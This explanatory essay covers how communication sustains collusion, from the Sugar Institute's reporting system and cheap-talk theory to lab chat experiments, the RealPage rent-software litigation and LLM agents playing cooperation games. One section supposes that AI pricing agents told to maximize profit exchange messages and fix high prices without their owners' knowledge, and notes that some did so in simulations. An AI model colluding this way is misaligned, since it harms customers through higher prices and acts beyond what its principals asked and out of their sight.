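The Institute never fixed prices or set quotas. Under its Code of Ethics, members were to announce their prices publicly and charge every customer the same, so that Coca-Cola would pay as much per pound as a small grocer. Other rules blocked ways of hiding a discount. For example, a broker who owned a warehouse could effectively cut the price by storing a customer's sugar for free, so the Institute wanted the two businesses kept separate. Within a year, the refiners' markup over marginal cost, as a share of the price, had doubled.

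### What the refiners reported

Every week, members sent the Institute's staff their figures for production, deliveries and stocks. The staff replaced each firm's name with a code letter, added up the figures and sent out only the totals, some by state. A refiner could then work out its market share. If its deliveries fell while the industry's held steady, a rival was probably giving secret discounts. If both fell, demand was weak and there was no rival to punish.

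McCahan's stocks of refined sugar, for instance, rose between June 1930 and June 1931, which might have meant it was losing customers to secret price cuts. Place pointed out to McCahan's president that the firm's share of the industry's stocks had fallen over the same period, so other refiners' stocks had grown faster.

Sales figures would have exposed a discount sooner than delivery figures. Refiners sold most of their sugar in bursts, because a price increase took effect the day after it was announced and customers hurried to buy at the old price. They then took delivery over the next thirty days or so. But American Sugar Refining, which had about a quarter of the market, refused to report its sales, and its president said they were no one's business. Genesove and Mullin suggest that the firm was large enough to judge the market from its own sales, so it would have revealed more than it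 learned by sharing them.

Three other members, including the second and third largest, then stopped reporting sales too. The Institute's secretary responded by sending sales totals only to firms that contributed to them. This worked until February 1930, when the California refiner C&H, which had joined late, withdrew its figures because five others were not reporting. By May only four southern refiners were left, and the Institute gave up. With fewer firms contributing, the totals were a poorer guide to the market and made it easier to work out each contributor's sales.

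The reports that members did send were mostly honest. Genesove and Mullin found only one apparent case of deliberate misreporting, although the Institute never audited members' production, delivery or sales figures. A false figure would have had to be consistent with what brokers and customers knew and with the refiner's raw sugar purchases, which outsiders could partly observe.

### How they handled suspicion

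The one case concerned contracts. The Institute wanted customers to take delivery within thirty days, and members reported how much of the sugar they had sold was still awaiting delivery instructions from customers. These figures went out firm by firm, unlike the weekly totals. In January 1930 the National refinery's representative told Place that other refiners were reporting instructions they had never received, so National would stop reporting and stop pressing its own customers to take delivery.

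At the meeting that followed, two refiners admitted that the grocery chain A&P had sent them dummy instructions, which it meant to cancel later, and that they had counted these as real. National had refused similar instructions from A&P. A week later, National agreed to resume reporting on the understanding that everyone would report honestly.

A mistaken suspicion could have been just as damaging. In March 1929 the president of C&H believed that eastern refiners had won extra sales by letting customers exceed the thirty days. He said he would cut his price if he found that C&H had sold less than its proper share. The Institute's secretary replied that sales statistics would prevent anyone from holding an "imaginary grievance". Without the statistics, C&H could have started a price war against firms that had done nothing wrong.

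*Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (Genesove and Mullin, 2001) argues that the refiners' meetings did much to keep members in line, whereas in the usual theory of cartels the threat of a price war does this and there is little to discuss. Members used the meetings to interpret and adapt the rules, to explain actions that others might mistake for cheating, and to decide whether someone had cheated. Some did cheat, and the others retaliated only to a limited extent. Threatening punishment is of little use until members agree on what counts as a violation and who has committed one. The Institute also had few formal powers. The directors could expel a member only by a two-thirds vote, and no firm had to supply a report that it had not approved.

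The rules against discounts began at the same time as the reports, so it is hard to tell how much the reports themselves raised prices. The refiners also had legitimate uses for the figures, such as planning production, though Genesove and Mullin think collusion was the main purpose. The Justice Department sued the Institute in 1931, the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1936, and the refiners dissolved it.

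### How unverifiable reports can expose a price cut

A refiner that sees only its own sales is under private monitoring, so it can't reliably apply a rule such as grim trigger. If it starts a price war after every bad week, it will start many when no rival has cheated, but if it tolerates bad weeks, rivals can cheat without being punished. The economist George Stigler described this difficulty in 1964.

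Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna's *On Communication and Collusion* (2016) proves that firms can sometimes deter secret price cuts by telling each other their sales, even if nobody can check the reports. In their model, two firms sell similar products. Each sets a price that the other can't see, and then learns only its own sales. The crucial assumption is that the firms' sales rise and fall together with the market while both charge the agreed price, but track each other less closely if one secretly charges much less. The price cut also reduces the other firm's average sales, but if sales are volatile, that firm may barely notice.

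After each round, both firms announce at the same time whether their sales were high or low. If the announcements match, the firms keep the agreed price. If not, they start a price war.

The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from the 2016 paper. Suppose that firms A and B earn these average weekly profits:

| | B keeps the price | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the price** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
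| **A cuts** | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |

A firm that keeps the price makes 55 in a week of high sales and loses 45 in a week of low sales. If both keep it, high and low sales are equally likely, so each firm averages 5. If A secretly cuts, B's chance of high sales falls to 45% and its average profit falls to 0, but B would need many weeks to distinguish the cut from bad luck.

| | Both keep the price | A secretly cuts |
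|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the firms' sales | 0.9 | 0 |
| B's chance of high sales | 50% | 45% |
| Chance that the announcements match | 95% | 55% at most |

With a correlation of 0.9, the two firms have the same sales level in 95% of weeks. So if A has kept the price and had high sales, announcing "high" gives it a 95% chance of matching B, compared with 5% for "low". The announcement affects nothing else, so A does best to tell the truth, as does B.

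Once firm A has cut its price, it can no longer infer anything about B's sales from its own, so it can only guess what B will announce. Its best guess is always "low", which is right 55% of the time. A is likely to be caught because it has lost the information it would need to lie well. B doesn't need a confession from A or have to verify anything.

The risk of a price war is enough to deter A if the discount factor is 0.8 and a war, once begun, never ends. Cutting its price for one week gains A 1 and raises the chance of a war from 5% to 45%. The agreement is worth 2 a week more than a war and survives each week with probability 0.95, so its total extra value is 2/(1 − 0.8 × 0.95), or about 8.3. That value starts next week, so it is worth 0.8 × 8.3, or about 6.7, this week. An extra 40% chance of losing 6.7 costs A about 2.7, which is more than the 1 it gains by cutting.

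Even honest firms will have a mismatch in one week out of twenty and then fight a price war. These wars reduce each firm's discounted average profit from 5 to 4.67 a week. If the correlation were 0.98 instead of 0.9, the average would be 4.92.

Now suppose the firms can't talk. We can find an upper limit on their profits without examining every strategy they might use. Imagine that A cuts its price every week. B can respond only to its own sales, and each week of cutting changes the chance of high sales by 5 percentage points. The chance that B keeps the price can therefore fall by at most 5 points in the second week, 10 in the third, and so on. Weighted by the discount factor, the average fall is at most 5 × 0.8/(1 − 0.8), or 20 points.

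If B would otherwise always keep the agreed price, A can thus cut its own price every week and B will still charge the agreed price at least 80% of the time. A then averages at least 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.4, which is more than the 5 it gets by complying. No threat of punishment from B would prevent this, because B can't target the punishment accurately enough.

The firms could still collude part of the time. Let c be the share of weeks, weighted by the discount factor, in which both keep the price, and suppose they compete in the rest. Each then averages 3 + 2c. By always cutting, a firm would get at least 3 + 3(c − 0.2). For the agreement to survive,

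3 + 2c ≥ 3 + 3(c − 0.2), which gives c ≤ 0.6.

Average profit without talk is therefore at most 3 + 2 × 0.6 = 4.2, compared with 4.67 with talk. (Weeks in which only one firm cuts don't raise this limit, because the two firms' combined profit is then the same as in a price war.)

Awaya and Krishna derive their limit the same way, by considering a firm that cheats in every round. *Communication and cooperation in repeated games* (Awaya and Krishna, 2019) extends the argument from price fixing to general repeated games with private monitoring. Without communication, every equilibrium payoff must be one that the agents could get in a single round from some pattern of play, possibly coordinated. In that pattern, no agent could gain more than a small amount ε by committing to one fixed action. The size of ε depends on the discount factor and on how well the agents can monitor each other. In the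 illustration it is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. With cheap talk, agents can get payoffs beyond this limit.

The advantage of talking depends on the conditions. Patient firms can wait for evidence, and above a discount factor of about 0.87 the limit in the illustration no longer rules out full collusion. Talk would also be useless if a secret price cut left the correlation unchanged, because the cheater could then predict its rival's announcement as well as an honest firm could.

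The refiners, like the firms in the model, compared figures to distinguish cheating from weak demand. But outsiders knew enough to catch a large lie, so the refiners' reports were partly verifiable. The Institute also circulated mostly totals, so a refiner could learn that someone was taking its customers without learning who. The refiners never managed to share sales figures for long, although these were the closest to what the model's firms exchange. The Institute is therefore good evidence that cartel members value one another's data, but weaker evidence that unverifiable reports are enough to sustain collusion.

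### Sellers who could chat in the laboratory

Economists who study real cartels mostly see the ones that were caught. In an experiment, they can decide who is allowed to talk. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, put 168 students at the University of Exeter into markets of two, four, six or eight sellers. Each seller chose a price from 0 to 100. The cheapest served all the customers at no cost, and sellers who tied for cheapest split the profit. In most markets the students played 29 rounds in silence and then 24 in which they could type messages to one another for a minute before choosing. Selling prices averaged as follows:

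| Sellers | Without chat | With chat | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 43 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 75 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 63 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 54 |

Prices rose in all 24 markets when chat began. Two sellers gained less from talking than four did because they were already colluding fairly well in silence. If firms form illegal cartels only where talking adds a lot, cartels may be less common in markets with very few firms than the ease of colluding there would suggest. But there were only six markets of each size. The evidence that four sellers gained more than two is borderline, and there is no clear evidence that the gains for six or eight sellers differed from the gains for two. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, also found that two firms colluded in silence more easily than larger groups did, in markets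 where firms choose quantities instead of prices.

The theory of repeated games does not easily explain the result for eight sellers. A seller who undercuts the others takes the whole market instead of one-eighth of it, so deterring this requires a discount factor of at least 7/8. After the twentieth round, the chance of another round was only 5/6. By this calculation, the sellers could not have sustained high prices with or without talk, yet with chat they charged an average of 55. Perhaps they felt bound by what they had written. The students in Charness's Prisoner's Dilemma readily broke their written promises, but they met a new partner each round, while these sellers stayed together.

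Fonseca and Normann reversed the order in six other markets of four sellers, letting them chat first and then making them play in silence. Prices in these markets averaged 67.0 after chat ended, compared with 6.0 for groups of four that had not yet talked. Practice doesn't explain the difference, because groups that never chatted averaged only 5.7 in their second phase. Prices drifted down after chat ended, and the groups varied widely. Even so, a court that estimates a cartel's damage by comparing prices before and after the cartel was broken up could set the damages too low, because former members may keep charging high prices without talking.

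Chat was less effective at repairing an agreement. When the selling price had fallen below 99, pairs of sellers who could chat got it back to 100 in the next round 19% of the time, and groups of eight did so only 1% of the time.

These sellers saw everyone's prices after each round, so they did not need reports to detect cheating. The experiment tests whether talk helps rivals agree and stay on good terms, which was only part of what the sugar refiners needed.

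### Which messages lasted

Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, examined what sellers have to say to each other for collusion to last. Students at Case Western Reserve University played a two-period game up to twenty times, with a new partner each time. In the first period, two sellers who both charged a high price earned 60 each, but a seller who charged a medium price while the other charged a high one earned 114. In the second period, each seller earned 120 if both chose high, 90 if both chose medium and 30 if both chose low.

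Two sellers who choose high in both periods earn 180 each. A seller who cheats in the first period earns 114 in that period and finishes with 204 if both then choose medium. Cheating is unprofitable only if both choose low in the second period, which reduces the cheat's total to 144. A credible threat must therefore be to choose low, the harshest punishment, even though this costs the victim as much as the cheat.

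The students played the first ten games without messages, and by the end of those games only 4% were choosing the high price in the first period. Some could then propose first-period prices from a menu. Collusion among them rose briefly but had almost disappeared by the last game. Others had a menu that also let them propose how to respond to cheating, and they did little better, with 12% choosing the high price at the end. The punishments they threatened were often too mild to make cheating unprofitable.

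Students who could chat freely before the game did much better. Their collusion also declined at first but then recovered, and 72% chose the high price in the last game. Cooper and Kühn estimate that sending a credible threat reduced a player's own probability of cheating by 40%, and that receiving one reduced it by 26%. Promises to be trustworthy reduced the sender's cheating by 19% but did not reduce the receiver's. These estimates are less reliable than the comparison between types of communication, because the players chose what to write. Players who understood the game well may have been more likely both to make a credible threat and to keep the agreement.

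Another group could also chat between the two periods. Collusion was higher in this group than in any other and never declined, although in theory the second chat should have destroyed it. Once a seller has cheated, both sellers do better by forgiving and choosing the high price than by carrying out the punishment, so a seller who expects forgiveness has no reason to fear the threat. Victims did impose smaller financial punishments, but they also used the second chat to reproach the players who had cheated them, often and with enthusiasm. Cooper and Kühn think these reproaches were an effective punishment that cost the victims little money. The sugar refiners met regularly and could also reproach one another, which may help explain how they kept colluding with so little retaliation.

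What firms talk about also affects prices. *Communication and Market Sharing* (Freitag, Roux and Thöni, 2020) compared hard information (verifiable facts about what firms have done) with soft information (unverifiable statements about what they will do). Prices rose only slightly when firms shared hard information and substantially when they shared soft information. The Institute's statistics were closer to hard information, and its meetings allowed refiners to exchange soft information.

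*Choosing between explicit cartel formation and tacit collusion* reports an experiment in which sellers who could be fined were less likely to discuss price fixing explicitly. Average prices were lower when their messages were less explicit.

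## Landlords who pooled rent data through RealPage

The sugar refiners shared mostly industry totals and set their own prices. American landlords who used software from RealPage, a Texas company, gave the company details of individual leases and received a daily recommended rent for each type of apartment. The US Justice Department and a group of states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025. Much of what the public knows about the software comes from the amended complaint, *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), which gives only the plaintiffs' account. The claims against RealPage never went to trial.

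### What the landlords sent and what came back

Landlords who used RealPage's YieldStar or its successor, AI Revenue Management, supplied new data every night on each lease's rent after discounts, its length and status, and how many people had visited the building or applied. Rivals could not have found much of this on their own. Websites list asking rents for empty apartments, for example, but not the rents that tenants pay when they renew. The two products priced about 3 million apartments, but RealPage could draw on data from over 16 million because landlords also used its other software. RealPage staff also made more than 50,000 phone calls a month to ask landlords about rents and occupancy.

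The software used landlords' leases to calculate a rent for each floor plan, meaning a group of similar apartments in one building, but didn't show landlords one another's leases. It picked comparable buildings nearby, forecast how many apartments the landlord would rent, and checked whether leasing was on track. If it wasn't, or if rivals' rents had moved, the software recommended changing the rent. To decide how much, it estimated, partly from rivals' leases, how many tenants the landlord would gain or lose at each possible rent. RealPage told one client that this might justify raising a rent by $50 in a day instead of $10.

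Several built-in rules favored higher rents. The software never recommended a rent below the market minimum it calculated from rivals' leases, though it could go above the maximum. If it predicted that a building would miss its occupancy target, it lowered the target instead of cutting the rent. Once a floor plan had reached its target, the software recommended the highest rent that any comparable building charged. It could also add a premium to leases that would end when many rivals' apartments were due to become vacant, even if the landlord had rejected the recommended rent.

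A property manager could accept all the day's recommendations at once but had to justify each rejection in writing. If a RealPage adviser disagreed with a rejection, the adviser took it to the manager's boss. Between January 2017 and June 2023, landlords set rents for new leases within 1% of the recommendation 40–50% of the time. Nearly 60% of final rents were within 2.5% of the recommendation, and more than 85% were within 5%.

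These figures don't show how much the software changed rents. 5% of a $1,500 rent is $75, which matters to a tenant. By default, the software could apply daily changes of up to 3% automatically. If most recommended changes were that small, a manager who ignored them and kept yesterday's rent would usually have been within 5% of the recommended rent too.

Landlords also talked to one another directly. At a RealPage user meeting in May 2021, representatives of fifteen landlords typed their plans for renewal rents and discounts into the group chat, and one asked, "Are we deciding as a group to remove hesitation? :)". When a Greystar manager in Minnesota mentioned that another manager was holding back because of price-fixing laws, a manager at Cushman & Wakefield, a competitor, replied, "I'm happy to keep sharing so ask away."

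The refiners wanted figures mainly to find out whether anyone was cheating. That explanation fits the landlords less well, because the software did not report on any particular rival and many landlords often departed from its recommendations. It gave them better information about demand and a common method of responding to it. The information and the shared method affect tenants differently.

### When sellers gain by sharing what they know

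Sharing information can raise profits even if each seller sets its price independently. Xavier Vives's *Duopoly Information Equilibrium* (1984) and Esther Gal-Or's *Information Transmission* (1986) show when this happens. In their models, two firms sell products that customers can substitute for each other. Before learning anything, each firm decides whether to commit to truthfully revealing whatever it learns. Its best choice is as follows.

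| | Firms are unsure of demand, which affects both | Each firm has private information about its own costs |
|---|---|---|
| **Firms set quantities** | Conceal | Share |
| **Firms set prices** | Share | Conceal |

Whether a firm gains from sharing information depends on how its rival will react. Suppose two firms compete by choosing how much to produce. If one reveals that demand is strong, the other produces more, which pushes the price down just when the first has most to sell. But if the first reveals that its own costs are low, the rival expects it to produce a lot and cuts back, which helps the first firm. Clarke (1983) also argues that pooling information can reduce profits by making firms' output decisions more alike, although it makes collusion easier.

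Landlords set prices and are unsure of demand, so they belong in the bottom left cell. Suppose two landlords, A and B, have no costs, and that each rents out this many apartments:

a − 2 × (own rent) + (rival's rent)

Rents are in dollars a day. The number a is 60 when demand is weak and 120 when it is strong, and both are equally likely. A landlord earns the most by charging a quarter of the sum of a and the rival's rent. If only A knows the state of demand, B has to use the average of a, 90. In the first two rows below, the landlords compete, and in the third they choose the rents that maximize their combined income.

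| | Rent when demand is weak | Rent when demand is strong | Average rent | Average daily income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A knows demand | A 22.50, B 30 | A 37.50, B 30 | 30 | A 1,912.50, B 1,800 |
| Both know and compete | 20 | 40 | 30 | 2,000 each |
| Both know and coordinate | 30 | 60 | 45 | 2,250 each |

B gains from learning what A knows, and A also gains on average from sharing it. When B learns that demand is weak, it cuts its rent, and A's income falls from 1,012.50 to 800. When B learns that demand is strong, it raises its rent, and A's income rises from 2,812.50 to 3,200. The gain is larger than the loss because A has more tenants when demand is strong.

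This only works if B can trust the information. If B couldn't verify what A said, the information would be worthless, because A would always claim that demand was strong. RealPage largely avoided this problem by taking figures directly from the landlords' databases.

The average rent is the same in the first and second rows, but tenants are worse off in the second because they pay more when more of them are looking for a home. Economists measure tenants' benefit as the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they paid, and it falls from about 4,331 to 4,000 a day. But when demand is weak, rents fall and the two landlords together fill 80 apartments instead of 67.5. The example also ignores that real buildings have a fixed number of apartments. A landlord who overestimates demand leaves homes empty, so better forecasts can help tenants as well as landlords.

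Tenants are much worse off in the third row. Forecasts are no better than in the second row, but the average rent rises from 30 to 45, and each landlord fills an average of 45 apartments instead of 60. Tenants' benefit falls by 1,750, from 4,000 to 2,250, while the landlords together gain only 500.

The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) also accepts that pricing software may make a competitive market more efficient by helping landlords respond to market conditions, and it treats the harm from coordination separately. Someone has to study actual rents to work out whether landlords were competing or coordinating.

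### What happened to rents

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) made the most detailed attempt in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*. They used yearly rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 in 50 metropolitan areas. By 2019, the data covered 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments. No public list showed who used pricing software, so they assembled one from archived industry surveys, press releases and social media. About a quarter of the buildings used the software by 2019.

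They first compared users with non-users in the same area and quality range. They found the same pattern as in the example above, where an informed landlord charges less than an uninformed one when demand is weak and more when it is strong. In the recession of 2008–2010, buildings with the software had lower rents and higher occupancy than others. In the recovery of 2014–2016, they had higher rents and lower occupancy.

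This supports the defense that the software only helped rents follow demand, because landlords who coordinated should have charged more than their competitors in the recession too. But the comparison doesn't rule out coordination, since coordinating and following demand more closely would both raise users' rents in a recovery.

Calder-Wang and Kim next compared neighborhoods. Where more landlords used the same software, its users charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. Better information alone should have moved rents and occupancy in the same direction. The number of landlords using a different company's software made no clear difference. But higher costs in the neighborhoods where more landlords shared software could have produced the same pattern, so they needed a third step.

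For ten cities, they estimated how readily renters move to another building when rents change. They used this to calculate each building's markup over cost under two theories. In the first, each manager maximizes the building's own profit. In the second, all users of the same software maximize their combined profit. Subtracting each markup from the actual rent gives two estimates of the building's costs. If a theory is correct, the unexplained part of its cost estimate should be unrelated to certain market conditions that affect markups but not costs. Before RealPage bought LRO, the main competitor of its YieldStar software, in December 2017, the combined-profit theory did better on this test for both YieldStar users and LRO users. They found no significant evidence that the two groups coordinated with each other. For the period after the purchase, the test was inconclusive.

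The difference between the two markups averages $25 a month per apartment. Across the 4.2 million apartments whose landlords used the software, that comes to about $1.3 billion a year (Calder-Wang and Kim put it at about $1.5 billion). Both markups are calculated, so the $25 depends on the model of what renters want. It is not a rent increase observed when buildings adopted the software. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the software and stress that they did not detect any act of coordination. They can tell that rents looked as if users were maximizing combined profit, but they cannot tell how that came about.

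Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, whose results PYMNTS published in summary, offer an explanation for why a cartel would gain only $25. When most apartments are full, a landlord who raises the rent loses few tenants to rivals, because the rivals have little room for them. Landlords can therefore already raise rents somewhat on their own, and coordinating adds less.

The recession result seems to conflict with the government's claim that the software resisted rent cuts in weak markets, but both may be right. The recession in the study ended in 2010, and the study's data ends before RealPage launched AI Revenue Management in 2020 and made the rule for full buildings more aggressive in 2022. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) are developing another test, of whether any information that landlords might have had could explain their rents without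 collusion.

### How the cases ended

RealPage and the Justice Department agreed to a settlement in November 2025. According to Real Estate News (2025), it included no financial penalty and no admission of wrongdoing. A federal judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the terms, which set different rules for calculating rents and for training the software's statistical models. With narrow exceptions, RealPage may no longer use competing landlords' private data to calculate a rent. It may still train models on such data if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from a current lease. Its existing models may distinguish between states but not between cities, and new models trained on private data may not distinguish between any places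 within the country.

Under the settlement, RealPage may still recommend rents, and landlords may still accept them automatically, but each landlord must choose its own settings. If the software caps how far a rent can fall, it must cap increases at the same percentage. RealPage may not lower occupancy targets artificially, reward landlords for following its advice, phone them for market data or host discussions of pricing strategy. A monitor will check compliance for three years. The settlement lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four.

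The landlords' settlements are stricter in some ways. Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 apartments, settled in July 2026. Under the terms in the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), it may not use outside software trained on other landlords' data, however old, agree with a competitor to use a particular product, or attend RealPage's user meetings. Multifamily Dive reported that by September 2026, Camden was the only one of the six landlords that had not settled with the department.

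Renters sued separately in Tennessee, and *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reported in November that a court had approved their settlements. The settling defendants denied wrongdoing, and according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the court did not decide who was right. The District of Columbia is pursuing its own case and reached settlements worth $9.3 million with two more landlords in September, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*. These cases have changed how the software works but leave open whether the old version was illegal.

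### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. High prices alone don't violate it, and neither does tacit collusion. Courts can infer an agreement from firms' behavior, but similar prices aren't enough. Courts also need evidence that the firms weren't acting independently, such as conduct that would have made no sense for any of them unless the others did the same.

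If there is an agreement, its type determines how courts judge it. Ordinary price fixing is illegal per se, which means it is illegal without proof that it raised prices. Courts judge most other agreements, including most exchanges of information, by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against any benefits. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) that exchanging price data with competitors is not illegal per se. Exchanges are more likely to be unlawful if there are few sellers and the data is recent, detailed and unavailable to customers. The data that landlords gave RealPage was all three, and in many neighborhoods a few landlords managed most of the apartments.

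Even so, the court in the renters' case applied the rule of reason. The 2026 article *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* lists the court's reasons: the landlords had started using the software at different times, had not communicated directly, had kept some control over their rents and had no means of enforcement, and pricing software was new to the courts. The government, however, later described a good deal of direct communication. In a similar case against another software company, Yardi, a federal court in Washington State decided that the per se rule applied.

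An antitrust case over pricing software is harder to win when the software doesn't pool competitors' data. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled that Las Vegas hotels had not restrained trade merely by each licensing the same pricing software. The software did not share one hotel's confidential information with the others.

McQuade (2025) argues that existing law does not adequately cover what RealPage did and that new legislation is needed. Some states have passed such laws. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, applies to any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method used by two or more people that relies on competitors' data, private or not, to influence prices. The law prohibits both using such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade and coercing anyone to adopt the algorithm's price. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because plaintiffs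 no longer have to allege facts that tend to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently. New York went further in 2025, but only for housing. A landlord there who knowingly or recklessly follows rent recommendations from software that pools landlords' data can be treated as having agreed not to compete.

### When no person made the agreement

Landlords chose to use RealPage and knew that rivals' data went into its recommendations. With AI agents, people might not be involved even to that extent. Suppose two competing sellers each tell an AI agent to maximize profit, and the agents exchange messages and settle on a high price, as some did in simulations. Neither seller asked for this or knew about it. Would this be an agreement under the Sherman Act, and if so, whose?

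There is a good case for holding the sellers responsible. A company can already be liable for an employee who fixes prices against its instructions. The messages would also contain an offer and an acceptance in plain words, which most cases about pricing software lack. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. It would be strange if two agents could bind their owners to a sale but could not make an agreement about prices. And if ignorance were a defense, sellers would have a reason not to read their agents' messages.

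The opposing argument starts from *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), in which the Supreme Court said a conspiracy requires "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". An employee who fixes prices has intentions, which the law attributes to the employer, but it is far from clear that software has any that could count. The rule about electronic contracts covers companies that chose to do business through machines, whereas these sellers may have wanted their agents to compete. Since successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, companies might stop using agents that would mostly have lowered prices.

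The case for holding the seller responsible seems stronger in civil lawsuits. The seller chose the agent, set its goal, kept the extra profit and could have restricted its messages, while the customers could not protect themselves. The case is weaker in criminal prosecutions, where prosecutors have to prove intent. A seller is much easier to hold responsible once someone there has read the messages and left the price in place. The European Court of Justice considered a comparable situation in *Eturas* (2016), where the operator of a shared booking system sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on discounts. The court held that agencies which knew of the message could be presumed to have colluded unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting or reporting it. Evidence that the message had been sent was not enough by itself to prove that an agency knew of it.

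Agents might exchange no messages but run on the same company's model, and both respond to a rise in demand by raising prices equally. Calder-Wang and Kim found signs of coordination only among landlords who used the same software, which gives some reason for concern. But two sellers don't make an agreement by buying the same product, just as they wouldn't by reading the same pricing textbook. *Gibson v. Cendyn* supports this conclusion. AB 325 would probably not change the result. A language model that two sellers use to set prices from competitors' public prices might well be a common pricing algorithm, but the law still requires an agreement or coercion.

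The provider's legal position depends largely on how it uses its customers' data. If it uses one seller's confidential prices to advise a competitor, it is doing much of what the government accused RealPage of doing. It could avoid this by keeping each seller's current data out of the advice it gives competitors, as the RealPage settlement requires. Agents built on the same model might still react to the market in the same way, and the settlement does not prevent that among landlords either.

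## Language models in small games with and without messages

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained to predict and write text. A language model agent is a system that uses an LLM to operate tools or make moves in a game. Researchers can have these agents play the games from the first section thousands of times, with and without a message channel, which would be far too expensive with people. Interpreting the results is harder because a message can affect an agent's choices in two ways. It may change what the agent expects the other to do, as the theory of cheap talk requires. It also adds to the agent's prompt, which is the text a model receives before it responds, and a model's choices depend on how its prompt is worded. Cooperation could therefore rise even if the agents learned nothing from each other.

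### One word in a Stag Hunt

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four models play a three-round Stag Hunt together: Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. If all four hunted stag, each got 10 points. If anyone hunted hare, the hare hunters got 3 each and the stag hunters got nothing. The cooperation rate was 0% without messages and 96.7% when each agent could first broadcast a single word. In the rounds where the agents cooperated, 73% of the words were "stag".

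The theory explains both results. A player should hunt stag only if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that all three of the others will. Suppose it thinks each of them has a 60% chance of hunting stag, independently. The chance that all three will is then 0.6³, or about 22%, so it should hunt hare. Extra players make cooperation without messages harder, and hearing "stag" from all of them can remove the doubt.

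Aumann's objection also barely applies to this version of the game. A hare hunter gets 3 points whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by persuading them to hunt stag. Clark, Kay and Sefton found that people cooperated much more after messages when the payoffs gave them no reason to mislead each other. This game is therefore a very easy test for a one-word channel.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In the paper's conference version, Madmoun and Lahlou (2026) report 48.3% cooperation with messages, half the earlier figure. Agents that could send a word also read in their prompts that it should help them coordinate with the others. The silent agents read no such advice, so some of the improvement may have come from the advice rather than the ability to send a word.

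Messages helped less when the players had a real conflict of interest. In another of Madmoun and Lahlou's games, four agents each received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so a contributor got back only 0.4 of each token it gave. Agents could then pay to punish one another. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but cut the average payoff from 184 to 128 tokens, because agents that announced they would cooperate attracted free riders and punishment.

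With a multiplier of 4, messages raised contributions from 55% to 100%, and payoffs rose slightly. But the pot was quadrupled and then split four ways, so each contributor got their token back in full. Since the agents lost nothing by contributing, they only had to agree to do it.

### More cooperation or steadier play

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, ran 19,200 ten-round games between pairs of agents. The agents didn't know how many rounds there would be. They ran on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than today's strongest systems. Each pair played one of four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma; the Stag Hunt; Snowdrift, where each player does best by doing the opposite of the other; or Harmony, where cooperating is best whatever the other does. Each game had one of six settings, such as business or international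 relations. In half the games, both agents wrote a sentence before every round and saw the other's sentence before choosing.

Talk made play much steadier. Averaged over all the games, agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation also rose, from 58.6% to 82.1%. The four models contributed very unequally to that rise:

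| Model | Cooperation without messages | Cooperation with messages | Switching without messages | Switching with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43.7% | 90.5% | 85.2% | 13.1% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 48.3% | 75.6% | 95.2% | 23.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.8% | 82.3% | 44.0% | 21.5% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% | 79.8% | 52.3% | 35.5% |

Without messages, 92% of Qwen agents and 83% of Granite agents across the four games switched between cooperating and defecting every round. They did this even in Harmony, where defecting always lowers an agent's score. An agent that alternates cooperates half the time whatever the payoffs are, so the low cooperation rates of these two models without messages are weak evidence of how they respond to incentives. The two models account for about four-fifths of the average rise in cooperation, so messages raised cooperation mostly by ending this alternation.

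Messages raised the share of cooperative moves by 18 to 24 percentage points in all four games. If the agents were using messages strategically, the effect should also have depended on the game, because talk has an obvious use in the Stag Hunt and hardly any in Harmony. The cooperative move was also always labeled A, so it's hard to rule out that the extra text pushed the models toward that letter.

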